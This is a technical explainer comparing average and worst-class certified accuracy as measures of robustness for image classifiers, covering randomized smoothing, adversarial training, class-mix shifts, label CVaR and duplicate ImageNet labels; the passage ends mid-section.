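# Worst-class error and average accuracy as measures of certified robustness

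## What the two measures count and what a certificate guarantees

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the picture too small for a person to notice can change the label they return. A certified classifier partly addresses this problem by returning, along with the label, a proof that no change below a certain size would alter it. Researchers mostly report the quality of such a classifier as the share of all test pictures that get both the right label and a proof that covers large enough changes. Because this figure is an average over every kind of picture in the test set, it can be high even when the classifier fails on most pictures of one kind. Some researchers therefore also report the result for the kind of picture on which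 the classifier does worst.

### Class error, average error and worst-class error

Take a classifier f that sorts inputs into K classes, and write x for an input and y for its true class. The class error of class k is the share of that class's inputs that f gets wrong:

eₖ = P( f(x) ≠ k | y = k )

The average error weights each class error by πₖ, the share of all inputs that belong to class k. These shares make up the class mix.

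e = Σₖ πₖ eₖ

The worst-class error is the largest of the eₖ. Average accuracy and worst-class accuracy are one minus the corresponding error. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023), a paper on training for the worst class, defines the same quantities for a general loss function, and counting mistakes is the simplest case.

Suppose ten classes are equally common, and a classifier gets 5% of the inputs wrong in each of nine classes and 60% in the tenth. Its average error is (9 × 5% + 60%) / 10 = 10.5%, and its worst-class error is 60%. A second classifier that gets 10.5% of the inputs wrong in every class has the same average error, but its worst-class error is 10.5%.

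The average also depends on the class mix. If the tenth class made up only 1% of the inputs and the other nine shared the rest equally, the first classifier's average error would be 5.55%. If the tenth class made up half of the inputs, it would be 32.5%. The worst-class error is 60% in both cases, because each class's error is calculated only from that class's inputs.

A confusion matrix gives the same information in more detail. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each column stands for a true class and each row for a label that the classifier returned. The entry in row i and column j is the share of class j's inputs that the classifier wrongly labels i, and the diagonal, where correct answers would go, holds zeros. Each column therefore adds up to the error for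 its class, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error. In the ten-class example, nine columns add up to 0.05 and one to 0.60.

How much does the average say about the worst class? Very little, it turns out, and the arithmetic is short. With K equally common classes the class errors add up to Ke. None of them can be negative, so no single one can exceed Ke, and none can exceed 1. The largest of them cannot lie below their mean. Hence

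e ≤ worst-class error ≤ min(1, Ke)

and both ends are reachable: the lower one when all classes do equally well, the upper one when as many of the mistakes as possible fall in a single class. A classifier with 90% accuracy on ten classes may therefore have a worst-class error anywhere from 10% to 100%. It can fail on one class entirely and be perfect on the other nine.

The upper limit on worst-class error falls below 100% only when average accuracy exceeds 1 − 1/K. With ten equally common classes, 95% accuracy limits the worst-class error to 50%, and 99% accuracy limits it to 10%. When class frequencies differ, the limit for class k is e/πₖ, where e is the average error and πₖ is the class's share of the data, so average accuracy constrains the error less for rarer classes.

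Most of the evidence on certified classifiers comes from three public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and automobiles. Tiny-ImageNet has 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes. It derives from ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Their test and validation sets contain the same number of images from each class, so the limits above apply directly.

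| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test or validation images per class | Average accuracy above which the worst-class error has a limit below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 50 | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | 50 | 99.9% |

Certified classifiers are far from the figures in the last column. On CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 71.4% overall and 38% on the worst class. An average at that level puts no upper limit on the worst-class error, so the worst-class error has to be measured. Knowing the worst-class error limits the average only slightly more. With ten equally common classes, a worst-class error of 60% is consistent with any average error from 6% to 60%.

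### Adversarial examples, adversarial training and certification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. To find one, an attacker searches for the nearest input with a different label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) explains that this search typically relies on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train the network. Distance can be measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, or by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 change of size 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value over its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to these attacks. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network trained on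 CIFAR-10 mislabeled about 7% of unaltered images, with modest differences between classes. When an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps, the network mislabeled 100% of the images in every class.

Adversarial training makes the network practise on such inputs. In place of the ordinary loss L on the training data, it minimizes the loss at the most damaging permitted change:

min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

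Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of images and trains the network on the altered images, either in place of the originals or alongside them. This helps a great deal against known attacks, but it does not prove that a network is robust, because a different attack may still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy against all permitted changes. Cullen and colleagues recount that adversarial training held off single-step attacks, that attackers then moved on to multi-step ones, and that they later defeated the next defence, defensive distillation, as well. Adversarially trained networks also do much better on some classes than on others, which Xu and colleagues named the "robust fairness" problem. The term, which is still in use, refers to labels such as "cat" and "automobile", not to social groups.

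Certification instead gives a lower limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no test on an input x. A "yes" at radius r means that every input within distance r of x gets the same label as x. Such a test is sound but need not be complete, so a "no" may mean that an adversarial example exists nearby, or only that the method could not rule one out. Complete methods exist, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that none had worked beyond networks of moderate size, about 100,000 activations. Other methods give up completeness for speed. Some pass a whole box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and check whether the label can change anywhere in the box. Others limit how fast the network's output can vary.

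Most work on large certified classifiers uses randomized smoothing because it needs no access to the inside of the network. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues called it the only certified defence that had worked on full-resolution ImageNet, but it now has competitors. Zargarbashi and colleagues list one, LipNeXt-2B, that reaches 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.14, with one pass through the network per image. Their own smoothed classifier reached 56.08% at that radius, but it used 2,000 passes per image and a different architecture.

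### Randomized smoothing step by step

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f, and builds a new classifier g from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value. Its standard deviation σ, called the smoothing noise, is the same for every input. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates them by sampling. It runs as follows for one image.

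1. Make 100 copies of the image, add fresh noise to each, and run them all through f. The label with the most votes becomes the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 further noisy copies and count how many of them get the candidate label. A separate, larger sample is necessary because the first one has already served to pick the winner.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the true probability of the candidate label. Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which inverts the binomial distribution, and set it so that the true probability lies below p in at most 0.1% of cases.
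4. If p is not above one half, abstain: the image gets no label and no certificate.
5. Otherwise return the candidate label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64, so no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the label. To reach p = 0.9, roughly 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies have to agree, 300 more than 90%, because of the confidence limit. The radius is about 0.13 at p = 0.6 and about 1.16 at p = 0.99.

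The formula comes from a worst-case argument, which is easiest to follow with two classes. The only known fact about f is that, under noise around x, it gives the top label with probability at least p. Now an attacker shifts x by δ. Of all the base classifiers that fit the known fact, which one gives the top label least often after the shift? Cohen and colleagues show that it is the one whose boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to δ. For that classifier the probability of the top label after the shift is

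Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and this stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier does at least as well. With more than two classes the full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Setting q = 1 − p, as the procedure does, gives back the shorter version.

If only p is known, no larger radius is provable, though a particular network may be stable much further out. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier returns the same label everywhere, yet its certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

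The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is slightly below 1 and the radius is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.12 that is about 0.46, so no image can get a certificate at radius 0.5. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.12 labelled 83% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00 the same three figures were 47%, 41% and 34%. They trained each base classifier on noisy images at the same σ, because a network trained only on clean images may not recognize anything under that much noise. Certification is also slow, taking 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card they used.

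### Certified error, and what a certificate leaves open

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. The definitions for plain error carry over once this stricter test replaces the old one. Writing R(x) for the certified radius of input x, the certified class error is

eₖ(r) = 1 − P( g(x) = k and R(x) ≥ r | y = k )

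and the average and the worst-class certified error follow from it as before. So do the limits that one sets on the other.

An input can fail the stricter test because its label is wrong, because the classifier abstained, or because the label is right but the radius is too small. If the 5% and 60% in the ten-class example are certified errors at radius 0.25, then of every hundred images in the tenth class, 35 might get a wrong label, 5 an abstention, and 20 the right label with a radius below 0.25. Certified error counts all 60 equally, but the last 20 fail only because robustness wasn't proved at radius 0.25, and some of them may have no adversarial example within that radius. A high certified error in one class is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an equally high plain error, and it helps to know which of the three causes produced it.

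Each class's error never falls as r grows, but it can rise at different rates across classes, so the worst class can change with the radius. Beyond the ceiling of about 3.8σ, every class has an error of 100%, so the average error equals the worst-class error.

A certificate concerns only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and is not, as much of the literature describes it, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since the present label may already be wrong. They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label, with a vote share of 75%. Every input gets a certificate, with a respectable radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, all of this classifier's predictions would be certified, but its average certified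 accuracy would be 10% and its worst-class accuracy would be zero, because it would mislabel every image in nine of the ten classes.

An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, and the certificate is still useful. If its radius is R and the attacker changed the image by less than R, the classifier gives the altered image the same label it would have given the original. That label may still be wrong. Researchers can check this on a test set, where they know the true labels, and certified accuracy includes that check, but nobody can do so when the classifier is in use. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm, and a slight rotation may be a large change in the ℓ2 norm.

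Stable mistakes seem to be common. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a "certified ratio" of 70.06% for a smoothed classifier whose certified accuracy was 56.08%. The gap suggests that about 14% of all images, or one in five of those with a certificate, had a certificate for a wrong prediction. At a radius of 0.75, the two figures were 45.54% and 41.12%, which suggests that about one in ten certificates was for a wrong prediction. If so, mistakes are less stable than correct answers on average.

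How a study counts wrongly labelled images can also reverse its conclusion. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) raised the smoothing noise σ on CIFAR-10 from 0.12 to 3.00 and computed the mean certified radius in two ways. Over correctly labelled images alone, the mean rose throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80. With wrongly labelled images counted as having radius zero, it rose from 0.28 to 0.51 at σ = 0.50, then fell to 0.32. The classifier was labelling fewer and fewer images correctly, so the first mean, which leaves out the errors, wrongly suggests that more noise always helps. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it includes every input.

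A smoothing certificate holds for each image on its own, apart from the 0.1% chance of an unlucky sample, so its strength does not depend on the class. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that needs 51 passes through the network per image instead of 2,000, but its guarantee is weaker. The rate at which it accepts images whose labels an attack has flipped is at most 5%, averaged over many inputs. They measured a rate of 2.29% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, but they warn that it can be higher in rare classes. With ten equally common classes, an average of 5% is compatible with 50% in one of them, and with ImageNet's thousand it is compatible with 100%.

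## The case for average certified accuracy

Papers on certified classifiers usually report one average over the whole test set, but few argue that this is the right figure to report. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It says that the highest accuracy a method can reach at a target radius is crucial for judging whether the method is viable, because more noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. It does not compare the average with any other way of combining the classes. The case for averaging therefore has to rest on how papers and leaderboards use it.

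### What papers and leaderboards report

The usual starting point is the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet, with the best smoothing noise for each radius, they certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Random guessing would classify about 0.1% of images correctly.

Carlini and colleagues got a large improvement from models that other people had already trained. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, they used a diffusion model, which removes noise from pictures, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labeled it. This gave 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and got 64.4%. Part of the gap may come from their use of σ = 0.5 and 1.0, since less noise helps at small radii.

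Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid noise altogether by building a network whose output can never change faster than its input. The certified radius follows from the top label's lead over the others, so it requires no sampling and has no sampling error. Their two-billion-parameter network reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network of this kind in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, they reached 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

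| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* | 71% | | |
| The same method as run by Sun and colleagues, 2025, better of two noise levels | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025, noise level chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026, no noise | | 22.4% | |

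Li, Xie and Li (2020) set up a public leaderboard of such results in *SoK*, a survey of the field. It lists 67.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 for DensePure, which also relies on a diffusion model. This is higher than any ImageNet figure in the table at that radius. Each entry gives a paper, one certified accuracy, the type of certificate and the place of publication, but no figure for the worst class or any other single class. The main results of Hu and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues do not include class figures either.

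Without per-class figures, averages at this level put no limit on the worst-class error. At 71% average certified accuracy on ImageNet, 290 of the 1,000 classes could have no certified correct image. Nothing suggests that the failures are that concentrated, but the published figures don't rule it out.

### An estimate of the failure rate in use

The main argument for the average is that it estimates how often the classifier will fail in practice. If the images in use come from the same source as the test images, certified accuracy on the test set estimates the chance of success on the next image.

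Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) explain in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* that ordinary machine learning assumes future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, and that an attacker breaks this assumption by altering inputs after they are drawn. Certified accuracy accounts for alterations up to a given size. If it is 49% at radius 0.5, about 490 of every thousand new images will get the right label even when someone alters all of them by less than 0.5. If every failure also does the same damage, a user who wants the least total damage should choose the classifier with the highest average certified accuracy.

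Certified accuracy does not deal with a change in the class mix. Suppose the shares of the classes change from πₖ in the test set to π′ₖ in use, while the images within each class stay the same kind of images. The average error then changes by

e′ − e = Σₖ (π′ₖ − πₖ) eₖ

and this can't be larger than t × (highest class error − lowest class error), where t is the total share of inputs that moves from some classes to others. In the ten-class example, raising the tenth class from a tenth of the inputs to half of them moves 40% of the inputs, and the class errors differ by 55 points, so the average error rises by 0.4 × 55 = 22 points. Had all classes had the same error, no change of mix would have made any difference.

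In a less artificial case, Jin and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 71.4% overall and 38% on the worst class, so the other nine classes must average about 75%. A user whose inputs never include the worst class could expect about 75%, while a user for whom it makes up half of the inputs could expect about 57%.

The standard test sets are balanced only because their makers built them that way, and few applications will encounter a thousand kinds of object equally often. The choice of classes also affects average certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained one of their architectures both on all of ImageNet and on a random 400 of its classes. At radius 1.0, it reached 21.1% on the full set and 30.0% on the smaller one.

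A user who knows the class errors can put their own class mix into the formula to get their expected failure rate, which they can't do with the average alone. The argument from expected failures is a good one, but it is also a reason for papers to publish the class errors next to the average.

### Every test image counts

The average also responds to changes in every class. Suppose two ten-class classifiers both have an error of 60% in the tenth class, but in each of the other nine the first has an error of 5% and the second 50%. Their average errors are 10.5% and 51%. Judged by worst-class error alone, they would rank equally, though almost any user would prefer the first.

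Average accuracy can also be measured more precisely than accuracy on a single class, because it uses more test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. At an accuracy of around 70%, two classifiers tested on separate samples of 10,000 images have to differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 images from a single class, the required difference is about 4 points.

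On ImageNet, certification takes so much compute that the average is often the only figure available. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on predicting certified radii without sampling, estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images instead, and the benchmark that accompanies the survey by Li and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset. A sample of 500 leaves at least half of the 1,000 classes without a single image, so it can't give a worst-class figure, but it can still give the average with a margin of error of about 4 points.

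But samples this small also weaken the claim that the average separates close methods. The ImageNet figures of Sun and colleagues are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that they too certified 500 images. At radius 0.5, their new method had 60.6% and the rival method had 55.8%, a difference of 24 images. On separate samples of 500, the gap would have to reach about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller gap can be convincing when both methods run on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree count, but that number cannot be calculated from the accuracies alone.

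The closest comparisons remain uncertain even on larger test sets. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, a small version of the network by Hu and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 71.2%, and an earlier network, BRONet, had 70.6%, a difference of 60 images out of 10,000. The average separates methods better than any class figure could, but differences of tenths of a point are too small to support a precise ranking.

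### One curve for each method

Plotting certified accuracy against radius gives a curve for each method. The curves rank the methods at any chosen radius, but they can cross, so the ranking can change with the radius. This happens in Sun and colleagues' results. Their method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which that choice is stable and the radius within which the label is stable. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 33.6%, compared with 34.8% for the plain smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5. At radius 2.0, it was 17.0%, compared with zero for the plain classifier.

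Some researchers reduce the curve to the average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve when wrongly labelled images count as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always returns the same label is right for a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, and with 100,000 noisy copies per image, each correctly labelled image gets the maximum radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 2 the average radius is about 0.76, more than the 0.51 that Mohapatra and colleagues got from their best real classifier.

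The same paper found that existing training methods raised the average radius while lowering robustness on hard images. It also showed that removing hard images from the training set could reproduce the field's apparent progress. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is less prone to this distortion, since an easy image counts only once, however large its radius becomes.

Jeong and colleagues observe that making a network more robust on one input can reduce its accuracy on others, and they design their training method around this. For each training image, the method estimates the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly. If the share is low, the network trains on only about that share of the copies, using the easiest ones. If the network labels every copy correctly, the method searches for harder noise and trains on that. They intend this to protect accuracy on hard images as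 well, and it raised certified robustness overall. But if most of the hard images belong to one class, a method of this kind trains the network for less robustness in that class, and an average over all classes would not show it.

The curves also depend on how much the certificate understates the classifier's robustness. Ettedgui and colleagues tested classifiers smoothed with uniform noise on CIFAR-10. For nearly half of the correctly labelled images, the right label became more likely as the noise widened, and they prove that this can't happen where the certificate is the best possible one. A higher curve may therefore reflect a tighter proof as much as a more robust classifier.

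Results since 2019 use average certified accuracy, so a new method that reported only its worst-class accuracy could not be compared with them. The convenience of a single curve does not favour the average in particular, since one could plot worst-class accuracy against radius just as easily. That convenience is instead a reason to fix the radius before comparing methods.

### Certificates at run time

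The last argument is that uneven performance across classes would do less harm to users because they can see when certification fails. Each certificate applies to a single input, so a user need not rely on any average. If the classifier can't certify an image, it reports that, and the user can take another picture or ask a person.

How visible abstentions are depends on the method. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures. The fast one runs 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds and returns a label or abstains, but it gives no radius. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures using 100 copies, 4% using 1,000 and 1% using 10,000. The other procedure, which does give a radius, took 110 seconds. Sun and colleagues (the 2025 paper on dual smoothing) still needed about 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies on a newer graphics card, which is too slow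 for a car or a camera. An attacker can also cause abstentions. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote so close to even that the fast procedure abstains most of the time, although the smoothed classifier's true label has not changed.

The networks of Hu and colleagues certify faster because they produce a radius in a single pass, so the run-time argument suits them best. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also run the network once, then sample from an approximate distribution of its outputs. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and a speedup of up to 494 times on small devices, and they argue that the guarantee still holds. However, their confidence limit covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, so their figures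 are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

Speed does not help with certificates for wrong labels, because users can't distinguish them from certificates for correct ones. Users who send uncertified images to a person need to know what share of images receive a certificate for a wrong label, and certified accuracy doesn't measure this. Warning users that the classifier is weak on cats would not be enough either, because they see only the label it returns and can't tell whether an image certified as "dog" is really a cat.

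## The case for worst-class error

Average certified accuracy estimates how often a classifier will fail if the inputs it meets in use resemble the test set. Researchers who prefer worst-class error doubt that the inputs will, because an attacker may choose which ones to alter, or the mix of classes may change even without an attack. Failures on some classes, such as pedestrians, may also matter so much that good results on trucks cannot make up for them.

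### An attacker who chooses the class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that an attacker can concentrate on the class a network recognizes least reliably, so a good average may give a false sense of robustness. They worked with adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates. One network averaged 48.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on cats, the weakest class, was more than 30 points lower. Under attack, it would have failed on about half of randomly chosen images, but on more than 80% of cats. Li and Liu measured a similar gap on CIFAR-10, with 46% accuracy under attack on average and 23% on the worst class.

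Certification gives a firmer figure than these tests against particular attacks. If an attacker picks class k, changes smaller than r can cause wrong labels on at most a share eₖ(r) of that class's images. The worst-class certified error is the largest of these shares. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Jin and colleagues, the limit is 62% for an attacker who picks the class and 28.6% for one who takes images at random. The real success rates are probably lower, because an image can count as a certified error without being mislabelled.

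An attacker has to know which class is weak to exploit it, but this may be easy to find out. Benz and colleagues compared five adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found much the same pattern of strong and weak classes in all of them. An attacker could therefore train their own network and look for its weak classes.

Worst-class error assumes a rather specific attacker, who is satisfied with a mistake in any class but cannot choose which images of that class to attack. An attacker who can also choose the image will nearly always find one on which the classifier fails. An attacker who needs a stop sign to go unrecognized gains nothing from a weakness on trucks, so the error on stop signs is the right measure for that attacker.

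### The worst of all class mixes

The class mix can also change without an attacker, for example when a road camera moves from a motorway to a town centre. A user who doesn't know the new mix can't recompute the average error for it, but the worst-class error is the highest that average could be under any mix.

Write wₖ for the share of class k in some possible mix, so that no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. Then

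max over w of Σₖ wₖ eₖ = maxₖ eₖ

Let M be the largest class error. Every eₖ is at most M, so Σₖ wₖ eₖ ≤ M Σₖ wₖ = M for any mix. A mix that contains only the worst class has an error of exactly M.

Geometrically, the possible mixes of three classes fill a triangle, and each corner is a mix with only one class in it. With more classes, the shape is a simplex. The weighted error is a linear function of the class shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where it equals the worst-class error. An attacker's choice of targets is also a class mix, so the same identity holds when an attacker picks the class.

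In decision theory, a minimax choice is one that makes the largest possible loss as small as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to data that fall into known groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the largest expected loss over all mixtures of the groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so the worst mixture is the single group with the highest expected loss. In their experiments, each group combines a label with another attribute, such as the background of a picture. If the label alone defines the groups and the loss counts mistakes, the highest expected group loss is the worst-class error, which several methods for training robust classifiers are designed to minimize.

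A classifier chosen for a guessed mix of classes may not be the best one if the actual mix is different. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, work out the effect of a wrong guess when there are two classes, 0 and 1. If errors on class 0 have weight q₀ and errors on class 1 have weight q₁, the best classifier predicts 1 whenever the probability of class 1 is above q₀/(q₀ + q₁). With equal weights, this threshold is one half. If class 1 becomes four times as common, relative to class 0, as it was in the training data, the threshold drops to one fifth. A classifier built for the old mix still predicts 0 when the probability is between one fifth and one half, where 1 is now the better prediction. More training data from the old mix would not help, because it improves the probability estimates but does not change the threshold.

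### Changes within a class

The identity holds only if the distribution of images within each class stays the same when the class mix changes. In practice, both often change together. A camera in a town centre records more pedestrians than one on a motorway, and it also records them closer up and partly hidden by parked cars.

Even ImageNet's training and validation sets differ in this way. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the training images for "canoe" mainly show canoes, while all the validation images show kayaks. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the class error mostly measures how well a classifier recognizes that building.

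Sagawa and colleagues show how much such changes can matter. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If that combination became the usual one in practice, the error for its class would approach 40%, even if the mix of classes stayed the same. A certificate would not protect against this, because a new background changes a picture far more than any certified radius allows.

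Worst-class error therefore limits the damage from a change in the class mix, but not from a change in what the classes look like. Dividing each class into finer groups would cover some changes in appearance, but someone has to label the groups, and each group has less data. In the bird experiment, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

### Shifts of limited size

The mix of classes that produces the worst-class error contains only the worst class, which is unrealistic. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too wide a range of conditions can lead to overly pessimistic models, optimized for situations that will not occur.

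A user can instead limit how far the mix may shift. Take the ten-class example, with an error of 5% in nine classes and 60% in the tenth, and suppose that no class's share may more than double. The tenth class can then make up at most 20% of the inputs, and the average error is at most

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

This is much closer to the ordinary average of 10.5% than to the worst-class error of 60%.

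Xu, Dan and colleagues give the general version, which they call label conditional value at risk, or label CVaR. Conditional value at risk is a measure from finance, the average loss over the worst share α of all cases. The label version treats the classes as the cases. It allows each class's share to grow by a factor of at most 1/α and takes the highest average error that results. A second formula gives the same number without a search over mixes:

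label CVaR = min over λ of [ λ + (1/α) Σₖ πₖ max(eₖ − λ, 0) ]

In the ten-class example with α = 1/2, the minimum is at λ = 5%. Only the tenth class has an error above 5%, by 55 points, so the formula gives 5% + 2 × 0.1 × 55% = 16%, as before. With equally common classes and α = 1/2, label CVaR is the mean error of the worse half of the classes. At α = 1 it equals the average error, and with ten equally common classes it reaches the worst-class error at α = 1/10.

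Which of two classifiers is better can depend on the limit on the shift. The table compares the classifier from the example with one that has 20% error in every class.

| Largest growth allowed in any class's share | Highest average error, 5% in nine classes and 60% in the tenth | Highest average error, 20% in every class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 20% |
| 2 times | 16% | 20% |
| 3 times | 21.5% | 20% |
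| 5 times | 32.5% | 20% |
| 10 times | 60% | 20% |

The uneven classifier is better as long as no share can grow more than about 2.7 times. The choice between average and worst-class error thus depends largely on how far the class mix might shift, which a user can investigate for a particular application. Xu, Dan and colleagues also allow a different limit for each class. If the tenth class could become five times as common and the other shares could at most double, the highest average error would again be 32.5%.

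Calculating label CVaR requires the error of every class, which papers rarely publish. The average and worst-class figures from Jin and colleagues only narrow it to between about 32% and 57% when a class's weight can at most double. It is near the lower end if the other nine classes have similar error, and near the upper end if four of them are almost as bad as the worst.

A limit on the shift suits changes that occur naturally, but it is of little use against an attacker, who can send as many images of the weak class as they like.

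### A class that needs its own guarantee

The safety argument applies even if the inputs don't change. Benz and colleagues give the example of a driving system that performs well on average but is vulnerable on the class "human", and Li and Liu make the same point about particular traffic signs. Even if pedestrians are rare both in the test set and on the road, recognizing trucks better doesn't make up for hitting a pedestrian.

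A limit on worst-class error is a limit on the error of every class. If worst-class error is at most 20%, so is the error on pedestrians, on cyclists and on stop signs. Nobody has to decide beforehand which classes are critical, which helps when one classifier has many users with different needs. A user who cares only about pedestrians, though, learns more from the error on pedestrians, since the worst class may be one that is harmless to get wrong.

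A useless classifier can easily satisfy a guarantee for one class alone. For example, a classifier that labels everything "pedestrian" never misses a pedestrian. Benz and colleagues produced a milder version of this problem by training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with extra weight on cats. At a weight of 100, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 94% to about 57%. The network would look better if judged by its error on cats alone, but much worse if judged by worst-class error.

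### Labels that nobody can tell apart

The main objection to worst-class error is that it may come from a class that nobody could classify. Suppose two labels, a and b, apply to exactly the same kind of image. A classifier answers a on some share p of these images and b on some share q, and p + q cannot exceed 1. Its error is 1 − p on class a and 1 − q on class b, so the two errors add up to

(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 2 − (p + q) ≥ 1

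and the larger of them is at least 50%. With three such labels it is at least two thirds. Partial overlap has a similar effect. If 80% of the images in each of two classes could equally well have come from the other, the errors add up to at least 80%, and the larger is at least 40%.

ImageNet has several pairs like this. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists "sunglasses" and "sunglass", "laptop" and "notebook", and "projectile, missile" and "missile" as pairs that cannot be told apart by meaning or by appearance. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary database in which a "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires with sunlight. Kisel and colleagues explain that this meaning got lost while people were collecting the images, and both classes now contain sunglasses. The workers who checked the images only had to confirm that the named object was present and did not see the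 alternative labels, so they had no chance to notice the duplication.

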